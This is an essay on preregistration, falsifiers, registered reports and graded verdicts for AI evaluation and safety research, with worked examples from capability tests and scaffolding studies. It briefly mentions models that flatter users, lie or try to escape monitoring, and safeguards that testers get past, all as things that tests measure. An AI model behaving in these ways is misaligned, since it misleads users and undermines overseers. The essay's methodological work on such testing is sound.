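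Developers could also say in advance which results would prove their claims about dangerous capabilities wrong. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold rested heavily on expert ratings, and Anthropic noted that no expert had yet given a Claude model the top score of 4. It could have promised before the tests to withdraw that finding if, say, two experts independently gave a 4. Two might have been the wrong number, but readers would have known how close the model had come to a different finding, and Anthropic would have had to explain itself if it ignored the rule.

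Tests may become uninformative within months, so a developer can write a new falsifier for each release, using whatever tests are informative at the time, as long as it does so before it sees the results.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires a developer at minimum to state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit on this criterion, the developer must also state whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues argue that registration would discourage developers from changing their criteria later when they have an incentive to do so.

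Their sample text describes an imaginary developer that has sent its rule to the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The developer will raise the model's risk tier to "Elevated Concern" if at least three of these five results occur:

- The model scores above the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- Access to the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
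- Testers who try to get past the safeguards succeed at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the next level of protection.

With a rule like this, the developer decides how to treat most mixed results before they happen. If the model beats the experts on the benchmarks and nothing else on the list occurs, the tier stays the same, and the developer doesn't need to argue that the benchmarks are unrepresentative. The rule also lets others criticize the developer's reasoning while there is still time to change it.

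Under this rule, a model could improve novices' performance by 60 points and have safeguards that fail nine times in ten, yet meet only two conditions and stay in the lower tier. Those two results together are more worrying than several of the combinations that would raise the tier. A better rule might let a large benefit to novices raise the tier by itself. McCaslin and colleagues offer the text only as an example of clear reporting, and their standard does not cover whether a developer's tests or conclusions are good.

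Nobody can list every bad result in advance. A developer that had written five conditions about capability would have had no rule for the safeguard failure that SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. The listed results are only a minimum, and a developer can raise the risk tier at any time because of something it didn't foresee. But if a listed result occurs and the developer wants to keep its original verdict, it has to say openly that it is overriding its own rule. McCaslin and colleagues allow such changes on that condition.

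The commitment needs to be recorded outside the final report, because a developer can write anything in that report after the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a system that gathers published test results into a common format, includes preregistration in its framework for good reporting but leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries.

### A registered study with a mixed result

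Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, provides a real example, including some of the embarrassments a registered plan can expose. Safety tests usually question a model directly, but everyday products often run the model inside a "scaffold", software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. Gringras wanted to know whether scores from direct questions still hold inside a scaffold.

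The study used six models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, as they were in February 2026. There were 2,617 test items. They covered social bias, common falsehoods, the refusal of harmful but not harmless requests, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- In "ReAct", the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator.
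- In the "multi-agent" scaffold, the same model, with different instructions, criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it.
- In "map-reduce", the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the answers.

This produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were to sycophancy items that an older Gemini model had answered by mistake in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

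Before collecting data, Gringras filed the hypotheses, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of two percentage points with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. A scaffold that shifted the average score by less than two points in either direction would count as making no practical difference. The table shows the averages across all models and tests, with changes calculated from unrounded rates.

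| Set-up | Safe answers | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Within the margin of 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

The intervals for the first two scaffolds exclude zero, so without a margin Gringras could truthfully have reported that both scaffolds made models "significantly" less safe. With a sample this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The registered margin committed Gringras to treating these differences as negligible, and the paper reports both the significance and the equivalence.

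But the averages combine changes in opposite directions. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias test by about 7.5 points and raised them on the falsehoods test by about 4, so the changes largely cancelled out. Only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct questions on a single test fell within the margin. Individual models diverged even more. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across the five models with usable data changed by 0.4 points.

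That average would badly mislead a company that uses Opus in a map-reduce scaffold. The precise number Gringras had registered could not make up for a measure that mixed very different things. The paper warns against relying on the average, and its abstract reports the opposite results for Opus and Llama soon after the finding of equivalence.

### What went wrong with the plan

Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular tests. The prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy succeeded, with a reduction of 2.1 points. The prediction that scaffolds would make models more willing to answer "unknown" on ambiguous bias questions held for the multi-agent scaffold but not for ReAct, and Gringras counts it as not confirmed. Gringras also expected the multi-agent scaffold to increase refusals of harmless requests, but it did not clearly do so. The last prediction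 was that scaffolds would make no difference on common falsehoods, but map-reduce cut the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

The most awkward problem was that the 500 sycophancy items in the original registration did not measure sycophancy. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention. Gringras added proper sycophancy items in an addendum to the registration and kept the old ones as a control, to show whether the scaffolds affected answers that had nothing to do with safety.

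This was a sensible repair, but it means the only successful prediction of the four rests on items that were not in the original plan. That success is stronger evidence if Gringras filed the addendum before seeing answers to the new items. The paper's introduction discloses the change, so readers know to check the timing, but the abstract mentions neither the mislabelled items nor the failed predictions.

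The paper lists its departures from the plan in a table. A configuration error set the scaffolds' answer-length limit to half the intended value. Gringras added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method, and tried far fewer alternative analyses than planned. Leaving out Opus, which had also helped build the testing software, lowered map-reduce's estimated harm from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

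One departure shows why a registered plan is useful. The plan called for another AI model to judge whether an answer counted as a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Returning to the registered method showed that the phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one comparison involving DeepSeek's model, the program showed a fall of 14.2 points where the judging model showed a rise of 3.6. Without a registered method, Gringras would have had no prior commitment to either set of results.

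The plan was less helpful for interpreting the main result. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually omits the answer options from the calls that handle the smaller questions. Gringras put the options back on 200 items from the bias and falsehoods tests, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the five models tested, and none of it in Llama 4. The drop of 7.3 points is real for anyone who runs these tests with this scaffold, but part of it probably reflects the missing options rather than a less safe model. To write a rule for invalid runs, such as "every call must see the answer options", Gringras would have had to decide beforehand whether missing options were part of what the study was measuring.

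### How many choices an experiment leaves open

The refusal scoring was one of dozens of choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 that researchers can adjust, knowingly or not, until they get the result they expected. They include which models to test, how to word the prompt, how much computing time to allow, whether to retry after a refusal, how to turn free text into a score, and which runs to exclude.

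To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment used nine models, three kinds of background instruction, three distances between the irrelevant number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers. These combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment, any of which a researcher could defend.

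The results could have supported almost any conclusion. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, some model versions scored below zero and others above 1. Depending on the versions chosen, a researcher could have reported that models are immune to anchoring, or could have reported consistent human-like anchoring in three models from different companies and presented their agreement as a check on the finding.

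Studies of people also give researchers many choices, but each new version takes money and time. Ordinary AI benchmarks are quick and inexpensive to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are quick, inexpensive and flexible, which Vaccaro considers the most dangerous combination. Many safety experiments fit this description, including tests of whether a model lies or tries to escape monitoring, because the team usually writes the scenario itself and can rewrite it in minutes.

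Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers would give the exact model version, the complete prompts and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If they planned to test several models or prompts, they would list and later report all of them. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried while developing the experiment. They could still adjust the design if they wrote down the rule for doing so beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot showed accuracy above 90%. They could also explore the data freely, as long as they labelled the results as exploratory.

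Naming the disproving result in advance would not have stopped Gringras from mislabelling the sycophancy items, because it does not check whether a question measures what its author thinks it measures. Listing the full text of the items at least lets someone else notice the error.

### Whether registration works in practice

Medicine has the longest experience of compulsory registration. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites Kaplan and Irvin (2015), who compared the share of statistically significant trial results before and after registration became mandatory in 2000. They found evidence that registries had somewhat reduced publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. Such comparisons are suggestive at best, because other things about medical research may have changed in the same period.

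We have good theoretical reasons to expect registration to help. Maziarz describes a simulation by Simmons and colleagues (2011) in which a psychologist could make five common choices after seeing the data, such as adding more observations or dropping one of three conditions. This raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to more than 60%. Fixing all five choices in advance would bring it back to 5%.

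Many plans specify much less than this, and researchers often depart from them. Maziarz reports that about half of the preregistered psychology experiments in one study failed to report every hypothesis in their plans. Another study, of 300 papers, found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. Observers of a clinical trial in the Netherlands saw researchers make decisions without realising that there were alternatives, so the researchers could not have registered those decisions in advance. And ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, did not at first ask researchers to name their trial's main outcome, so they could choose it after seeing the data.

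Registration does not guarantee publication. Choi cites an estimate that nearly half of the studies registered with the Open Science Framework remain unpublished, in many cases because the results were not clearly positive. But the registry still has a record of them. An AI company that quietly drops an unwelcome test leaves no trace unless it registered the test publicly.

The direct evidence that preregistration helps is mixed. One group of researchers looked for signs that it prevented the misuse of flexible analysis and found none. In economics, another group found less of this misuse where researchers had registered sufficiently detailed plans. A prominent 2023 paper appeared to show that preregistration and other rigorous methods made psychology findings highly replicable. Critics pointed out that it had no control group and that its authors had apparently not preregistered their main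 claim about preregistration. This criticism led to the paper's retraction.

This evidence gives little support to registration alone, but more to detailed plans that somebody compares with the finished paper. That fits the case for falsifiers fairly well, since a falsifier with all six parts is much harder to reinterpret than a general statement of what the team hopes to find.

The psychologist Mark Rubin has a more basic objection. According to Maziarz, Rubin argues that researchers can show their integrity in other ways, and that registration helps readers judge the severity of a test only if researchers are not allowed to depart from the plan. If Rubin is right about departures, Gringras's addendum undermined the purpose of registering.

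But following the original plan strictly would have been worse, because Gringras would have had to publish answers to factual questions as if they were evidence about sycophancy. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who has written in defence of preregistration, argues that a departure can make a conclusion more valid, for example when the plan contained a mistake. Readers can still judge the severity of the revised test if the report gives the date of each change, the reason for it, and what the researchers had already seen when they made it. It also helps to publish the results under the original plan, as Gringras did with the mislabelled items.

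### Registering after a look at the results

AI experiments are so cheap that some researchers doubt whether registering them makes sense. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Rerunning the published version will give the same result and will not reveal the versions that came out differently. Readers could search for those themselves, but reviewers have deadlines and large experiments still cost money. The researchers can disclose what they tried more easily because they already know it.

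A team can game registration by running the experiment privately, finding a version that works, registering it, and running it again. The plan will then match the paper perfectly. Vaccaro's form asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data and to describe their pilot tests. This makes the trick riskier for anyone who might later be found out, but Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can always lie.

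Safety tests allow some stronger protections. An outside evaluator can register the result that would prove the claim wrong before it gets access to the model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, so a plan with an earlier date could not have drawn on that model's results. A developer can register its plan while the model is still in training, though early versions may give it a fair idea of how the final one will do. Or someone else can write the test questions and keep them secret until the plan is registered. None of these options is very burdensome, and the first only requires the developer to wait before handing over the model.

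Naming a falsifier in advance does not stop researchers from choosing one that is too easy. Maziarz calls a related practice in crowded fields of research "pre-hacking". Scientists who know that small changes in design can change a result, and that surprising findings are easier to publish, register a design that is likely to contradict the existing literature. Even if they follow the plan exactly, the finding is still a product of their design choices.

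AI developers have a different incentive, but they can also register a test they already expect to pass. Suppose a company's last model scored 50% on a virology test, and the company expects the new one to score about 55%. It can register 75% as the score that would show the model to be dangerous. The new model scores 56%, and the company truthfully reports that it passed a preregistered test. If a model scoring 60% could already help someone make a weapon, the test was almost worthless by Mayo's standard, because a dangerous model would probably have passed too.

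To spot this, a reader needs the previous model's score, any early scores for the new one, and the argument for choosing 75%. The imaginary developer in STREAM's sample text sent its rule to two government institutes. This would establish when the rule was set, but it would show that 75% was sensible only if someone at the institutes examined the plan and could object before the tests began.

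## Accepting the study before the results are known: registered reports

Some scientific journals already offer registered reports. Peer reviewers examine the plan for a study while it can still be changed, and the journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone has run it. Supporters think that many failures stay hidden because journals choose papers by their results, and a dated plan in a registry does not change how journals choose.

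### Why failures go unpublished

Nosek and Lakens (2014) argued in *Registered Reports* that scientific culture gave researchers few incentives to report negative results or repeat each other's studies. A researcher who expects a journal to reject a failed experiment may leave it unpublished in the "file drawer", or rewrite the paper around the part that worked.

Publication bias can mislead readers even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 20 teams independently test a useless method for making models more truthful, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 64%. If only teams with positive results publish, readers will see any false positives but none of the failures. Preregistration would not prevent this, because all 20 teams could follow their plans. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*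 (2026), a paper about a failed way of shrinking language models, cites earlier work that makes the same point and recommends registered reports as the remedy.

Psychologists learned how unrepresentative their journals were by repeating published experiments on a large scale. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Publication bias was probably not the only cause of the gap, since the original researchers could also adjust their analyses. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which leaves policymakers with a poor understanding of what AI cannot do.

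### How the procedure works

A registered report goes through peer review twice, with the experiment in between.

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. They may include pilot data, but they have not yet run the main experiment.
2. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth answering and whether the plan could answer it. They can ask for changes or advise the editor to reject the plan.
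3. If the plan is good enough, the editor grants "in-principle acceptance". This is a promise to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results responsibly. They then usually lodge the plan in a registry, sometimes under a temporary embargo.
4. The researchers run the experiment. If they need to change something important, they consult the editor and disclose the change in the paper.
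5. Reviewers read the complete paper and check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. They cannot reopen the argument about the methods or recommend rejection because the results are disappointing. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.
6. The journal publishes the paper.

Preregistration requires only a dated plan, which nobody else has to read or approve. A registered report adds a review before the experiment is run, when criticism can still improve it. The journal also accepts the study before the results are known, so a failed experiment gives it no reason to reject the paper. An early reviewer might have caught Gringras's mislabelled sycophancy items.

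In the second review, reviewers can also check whether the study departed from its plan. Such departures are common in ordinary preregistered work. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reported on an analysis of 92 preregistered studies, only 15 of which had fully followed their plans. Even a well-meaning team can miss a departure. The researchers who tested the compression method wrote a program to enforce their registered plan and later found no evidence that it had ever run.

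The imaginary team wanted to halve a model's false reports and reduced them by a third. If its paper had already been accepted, the team would have less to gain from presenting this as a success. If it still claimed that the model was now honest, reviewers at the second stage could ask it to correct the claim.

A journal that has accepted a plan can still refuse the finished paper if a quality check agreed at the start fails, for example if the untreated model made too few false reports for the training to reduce. Such refusals are rare. At *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal that began offering the format in 2013, editors in the early 2020s were rejecting about 10% of plans and none of the completed studies, while rejecting about 90% of ordinary articles. The drawback is that the journal will normally publish a study even if reviewers first notice a flaw in its method at the second stage, with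 the flaw discussed as a limitation.

### What the evidence from psychology shows

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. In 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports, the results supported the first hypothesis.

An unselected set of studies is unlikely to reach 96% positive results. The share of positive results depends on the fraction of hypotheses that are true, *p*, and on power, the probability that a study detects a true effect. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the expected share is 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which is 80% if every hypothesis is true and about 43% if half are. Real studies vary in power, so these figures are only illustrative. But to reach 96% without selection, psychologists would have to test almost only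 true hypotheses, with power of about 96% or more.

Failures hidden by ordinary journals may not explain the whole 52-point gap, because authors choose which format to use. Someone who doubts a famous effect might choose a registered report because the journal will publish the study even if the effect doesn't appear. About half the hypotheses in registered reports come from attempts to repeat earlier work, and researchers may be especially keen to repeat findings they distrust. Authors may also choose the format for riskier ideas. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives explain part of the gap, which seems right.

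Studies of ordinary preregistration have found smaller differences or none. Toth and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others, while van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found similar rates in both groups. We would roughly expect this if the promise to publish matters, because ordinary preregistration doesn't include one. But researchers chose whether to preregister, just as they chose whether to submit registered reports, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

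Registered reports could produce more negative results simply by attracting badly designed studies. To check this, Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, as the Center for Open Science reported in 2021. Half the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals. Each researcher, partly blinded, read one paper of each kind in random order. They rated the question and methods before seeing the results, then rated the results and the paper as a whole.

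Registered reports scored higher on average than the ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They scored substantially higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and for overall quality. They scored slightly higher for the novelty of the question, but the uncertainty was large enough that the ordinary papers might have been a little better.

The comparison with papers by the same lead authors helps answer the objection that careful people prefer registered reports. But an author may still save the format for their best-planned project. The study also cannot separate the effect of early criticism from the effect of the promise to publish, and ratings of rigour do not measure whether the findings are true. The Center for Open Science promotes the format, and its research director, Tim Errington, was a lead author of the study. He acknowledged that a randomised trial would give firmer evidence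 about cause. Nosek (2022) set out a plan for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

### AI's brief experiment with the format

By June 2021, 295 journals had adopted registered reports, most of them in neuroscience and the social sciences. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked the websites of the top 20 AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Gundersen also could not find any registered reports about AI in *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes them in all sciences.

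Gundersen considered several possible objections to registered reports in AI research and concluded that there was no good case against them, at least for experiments that test a definite hypothesis. The field did not seem too theoretical, since an earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague had classed 81% of the papers at leading AI conferences as experimental. There was also reason to doubt that it was already rigorous enough, because other researchers had failed to reproduce many results on recommender systems and had found that several supposed improvements to a well-known kind of image generator were not improvements.

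The practical obstacles seemed more serious. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review. The field also rewards being first, so few people want to wait for reviewers before they start.

Some machine learning researchers had begun a trial a few months earlier, at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* calls the format pre-registration, but it was close to a registered report because reviewers judged proposals without results, and researchers ran their experiments after acceptance. The organisers complained that the field rewarded researchers for beating the best existing score, so groups left out their failures and others wasted time repeating them.

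The volume of finished work, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers. Most deal with technical problems such as tracking objects in video. The two closest to AI safety are about robustness, roughly how well a system copes with altered or hostile inputs. The workshop accepted ten more proposals in 2021, according to the organisers' page, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*. Authors submitted these by September 19, heard the decision on October 22, and had until the following May to deliver results. The trial then seems to have ended, since dblp's index page, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists only the 2020 and 2021 volumes.

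Interest had extended beyond the workshop. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) urged language technology journals to adopt registered reports, though none was known to have done so. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) pointed out that early criticism is especially valuable when computing is expensive, since a reviewer may catch a mistake before the team pays for the run. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) named one journal, *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, that let researchers submit a plan before the experiment.

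Software engineers have found a way to fit registered reports around conference deadlines. MSR's *Call for Registered Reports* invites study plans for its 2027 conference on mining software data, in partnership with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. The conference's reviewers assess the plan, and the finished study can go to the journal, so researchers don't need results by the next conference deadline. ICSME ran a similar track in 2026, although its *Call for Registrations* noted that the agreement with the journal was not yet final. AI conferences could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

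NeurIPS itself has since taken a different approach. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the December 2026 meeting welcomed failed and partial attempts to reproduce published work, but a partner journal had to accept the finished paper first, so researchers had no guarantee when they began. This should help people who already have a negative result, but it may do less for those deciding whether to run a risky test.

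### Proposals for safety research

AI safety has no established journal that offers registered reports, and no major safety funder appears to require them. Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed something similar, a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The registry would also let researchers see what others had already tried and avoid repeating it.

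Scher came to doubt the idea. Experienced reviewers might have better uses for their time, and the registry would need support from researchers who had no particular reason to join. A failed experiment also provides little evidence about a method if the team was incompetent. First-stage review would help with the last problem, since reviewers could reject a weak design before anyone ran it, but it would take even more of their time. Scher thought that small grants for writing up negative results might bring some of the same benefit with fewer resources.

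Funders could also reduce the work by reviewing plans jointly with journals. Some funders and journals in other fields have done this, so that researchers received the money and the promise of publication at about the same time. Safety funders already have to read proposals, and many of their applicants describe their experiments in some detail.

Another researcher has applied for funding to start a team that would replicate AI safety papers. The team would rebuild each experiment from the published description, look for anything odd, and include the original authors' comments if they disagreed with the outcome. The researcher expects most papers to hold up, with minor problems at most, and thinks influential papers are more likely to be incomplete than plainly wrong. One example is work by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, on training a model with deliberately difficult inputs. Redwood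 later acknowledged that parts of its original write-up were misleading.

Replication could reveal weaknesses that a paper played down, but not experiments that nobody wrote up. Registered reports could reveal those experiments only for teams that submitted their plans.

### A negative result published without a guarantee

Researchers sometimes publish failures voluntarily. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, posted *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a recognisable concept, which would make models easier to understand and monitor.

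The team tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They compared these features with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used a small set of autoencoder features could do well on familiar data but were clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

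The detectors still had some benefits because they relied on few features, which let the team inspect them and spot accidental patterns in the data that might mislead a classifier. The team stated that sparse autoencoders were not useless and decided to keep them as a tool, but to give basic research on them lower priority. The team reported this mixed result well by announcing the failure in the title, naming the simpler method that performed better, and changing its research plans accordingly.

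Defenders of sparse autoencoders could reply that the test favoured probes. Probes are well suited to detecting concepts that researchers can already label, but autoencoders may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Reviewers of a registered plan could have raised this before the experiment and perhaps asked for a second task. The team would then have had better evidence for deciding how much work on autoencoders to give up.

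The case shows that a well-known team can publish a failure without a journal promising in advance to accept it. It is weak evidence that the promise is unnecessary, because we cannot count the failures that other teams left unpublished. A student who needs a paper to get a job risks more by spending a year on a test that may fail than an established team does by posting an update.

### Time, secrecy and who makes the promise

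First-stage review usually delays the start of research by several months, which is too long for most pre-release tests. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the NeurIPS workshop took about five weeks to decide on a short proposal.

Reviewers can work faster when they have agreed to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several journals formed a network that aimed to finish the first round of review in seven days, and nearly 900 scientists volunteered. This was an emergency effort, and the journal that started it had published only six completed registered reports from the scheme by about 2021. AI developers might have to pay reviewers to be available.

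They could also start the review before the model is ready. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers settle their method on current models, list which future models would qualify, and run the real test on the first of these to be released. The paper proposes this for preregistration, but reviewers could approve such a plan while the researchers wait for the release. A developer could likewise register a safety test and have it reviewed while its next model is in training, though the plan would have to allow for unexpected changes, such as a new safeguard that alters how the test must run.

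Registered reports are a poor fit for exploratory work, as Gundersen accepts. A tester who spends a week trying to provoke strange behaviour cannot list the hypotheses beforehand, and shouldn't have to. If the tester finds something important, a later experiment to measure how often it happens could be a registered report.

Registration is also harder when parts of the research must stay secret. Scher worried that a registry might draw attention to dangerous research, and that going silent after registering a study might reveal something. Scher also thought researchers should not be bound to publish hazardous results. A developer could instead send the plan to a government institute, as the imaginary company in STREAM's sample text does. The institute's staff would review the plan in confidence, check the results against it, and publish their verdict without the dangerous details. Readers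 would have to trust the institute, because they could not compare the plan with the results themselves. Journals have had a milder version of this problem. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals that had adopted registered reports required authors to make the accepted plan public.

A journal's promise to publish whatever the result protects researchers who want to report a failure from an editor who might refuse it. A developer publishes its own system card, but it may be reluctant to report that its model gave novices substantial help with a weapon. In-principle acceptance would achieve little here unless the developer agreed in advance to let the institute publish the verdict over its objections. Developers may resist this, but without such an agreement they could still withhold the result.

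Given these drawbacks, registered reports make most sense for tests that are expensive, hard to repeat and likely to be decisive. A trial of whether Mythos 5.1 helps people without specialist training carry out a safe imitation of weapons work would be a good candidate. A few weeks of review would add little delay, since recruiting participants takes time anyway, and could catch a design mistake that would otherwise waste the whole trial. Preregistration should be enough for a virology quiz that the company can rerun in an afternoon.

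## Using a fixed scale of verdicts

When a journal accepts a study in advance, the researchers still have to decide how to describe the outcome. Suppose they aimed for an improvement of 10 points and measured 8. They could truthfully write that their method "substantially reduced" the problem, "narrowly missed" its target or "showed promise", and each phrase would give readers a different impression. With a graded verdict, they choose from a short, ordered list of labels. Each label has a written rule, so anyone who applies the rules to the same numbers should get the same label.

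A pass-or-fail scale also follows a fixed rule, but it discards too much information. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) sorted 85 comparisons between treatments, from 51 British trials, by where their confidence intervals lay. Twenty showed a statistically significant difference, and a pass-or-fail rule would count the other 65 as failures. But in 19 of those 65, the interval was narrow enough to exclude any important difference, so doctors could treat the two treatments as about equally good. In another 20, either treatment might still have been better by an important margin, so the trial had not answered its question. The remaining 26 excluded an important advantage for one treatment but not for the other.

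Significance is also a poor pass mark because it ignores the size of the effect. *Clinical significance in pediatric oncology randomized controlled treatment trials*, a review of children's cancer trials, found that 12 of 47 non-significant results might still reflect a clinically important effect, and that two of the 24 significant results were definitely too small to matter to patients.

Free prose can express all these distinctions, but authors can also use it to choose a tone. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) reports that medical reviewers have described weak results as "limited evidence", "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support". These phrases have no agreed order, so a reader cannot tell whether "limited" is better or worse than "insufficient".

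### Deriving the verdicts from the interval

When a team has set a target for a measure on which larger numbers are better, such as the reduction in a model's rate of lying, the 95% interval for the effect can lie in five places relative to zero and the target.

| Verdict | Where the interval lies |
|---|---|
| Target met | Entirely at or above the target |
| Effect shown, target unresolved | Entirely above zero, but with its lower end below the target and its upper end at or above it |
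| Undecided | From zero or below up to the target or beyond |
| Target missed | Entirely below the target, but not entirely below zero |
| Harmful | Entirely below zero |

Every interval belongs in exactly one row. If its upper end is below the target, the method has missed the target, and the verdict depends only on whether the method did harm. If its upper end reaches the target, the verdict depends on whether the lower end also reaches the target, falls between zero and the target, or is zero or below.

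When a result misses its target, the team should also report whether the interval excludes zero. This helps distinguish a method that had a real but insufficient effect, as with the imaginary team that cut false reports by a third instead of half, from a method that did nothing.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, also distinguishes five patterns, although it compares intervals with a band of negligible effects on both sides of zero. Simpler schemes tend to merge results that call for different decisions:

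- *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) proposes the verdicts "positive", "negative" and "inconclusive". A positive result can be precise or very imprecise, and the paper concedes that three categories are sometimes not enough.
- *norregel* (2026), a test of what language models know about dated figures in Norwegian law, uses "supported", "inconclusive" and "no effect of interest". A hypothesis is "supported" whenever the effect is statistically significant, even if it is smaller than the 10 points that the study treats as the smallest interesting effect.
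- *Comparative Effectiveness of Exercise and Protein-Based Interventions*, a medical review, labels a treatment "ineffective or uncertain" if the interval includes zero. A patient would want to know which.
- *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of fast AI controllers for a game and a simulated conveyor belt, has strict rules for "failure" and "strong success" but defines "partial success" as every other outcome. A controller that barely beat the old one would get the same label as one that just missed strong success.

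Evaluators can use the same method for dangerous capabilities by replacing the target with the rule-out score. If the interval includes that score, the result is unresolved. McCaslin and colleagues already want developers to publish these scores and the uncertainty in their results. Readers could then work out the verdicts themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that a new kind of training will cut the rate of sycophantic answers from its models by at least 10 percentage points and lower their accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2 points. It tests three models, each on 1,000 separate prompts before the training and another 1,000 after. It also checks the accuracy of one of them, model A, on 5,000 questions each time.

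| Model and measure | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sycophantic answers | 30% | 15% | Cut of 15 (11.4 to 18.6) | Target met |
| B, sycophantic answers | 30% | 22% | Cut of 8 (4.2 to 11.8) | Effect shown, target unresolved |
| C, sycophantic answers | 30% | 29% | Cut of 1 (−3.0 to 5.0) | Target missed |
| A, accuracy | 80% | 76% | Loss of 4 (2.4 to 5.6) | Limit broken |

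On a pass-or-fail scale, B and C would both fail, although the training clearly helped B and might have reached the target, whereas a cut of 10 points is not plausible for C on these data. More testing could settle whether B reached the target. If B showed the same rates on 5,000 prompts each time, its interval would shrink to between 6.3 and 9.7, and the verdict would become "target missed, smaller effect shown". With only 100 prompts each time, C's interval would have been about −11.6 to 13.6, and its verdict would have been "undecided".

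Model A has the best result on sycophancy but still fails the joint claim. The developer promised a large cut in sycophancy with an accuracy loss of no more than 2 points, and even the low end of the interval for that loss is 2.4 points. A larger cut in sycophancy can't make up for this, because the developer did not specify a trade-off between the two. The summary could read: "Claim not met. The sycophancy target was met, with a cut of 15 points (11.4 to 18.6), but accuracy fell by 4 points (2.4 to 5.6), more than the 2 allowed."

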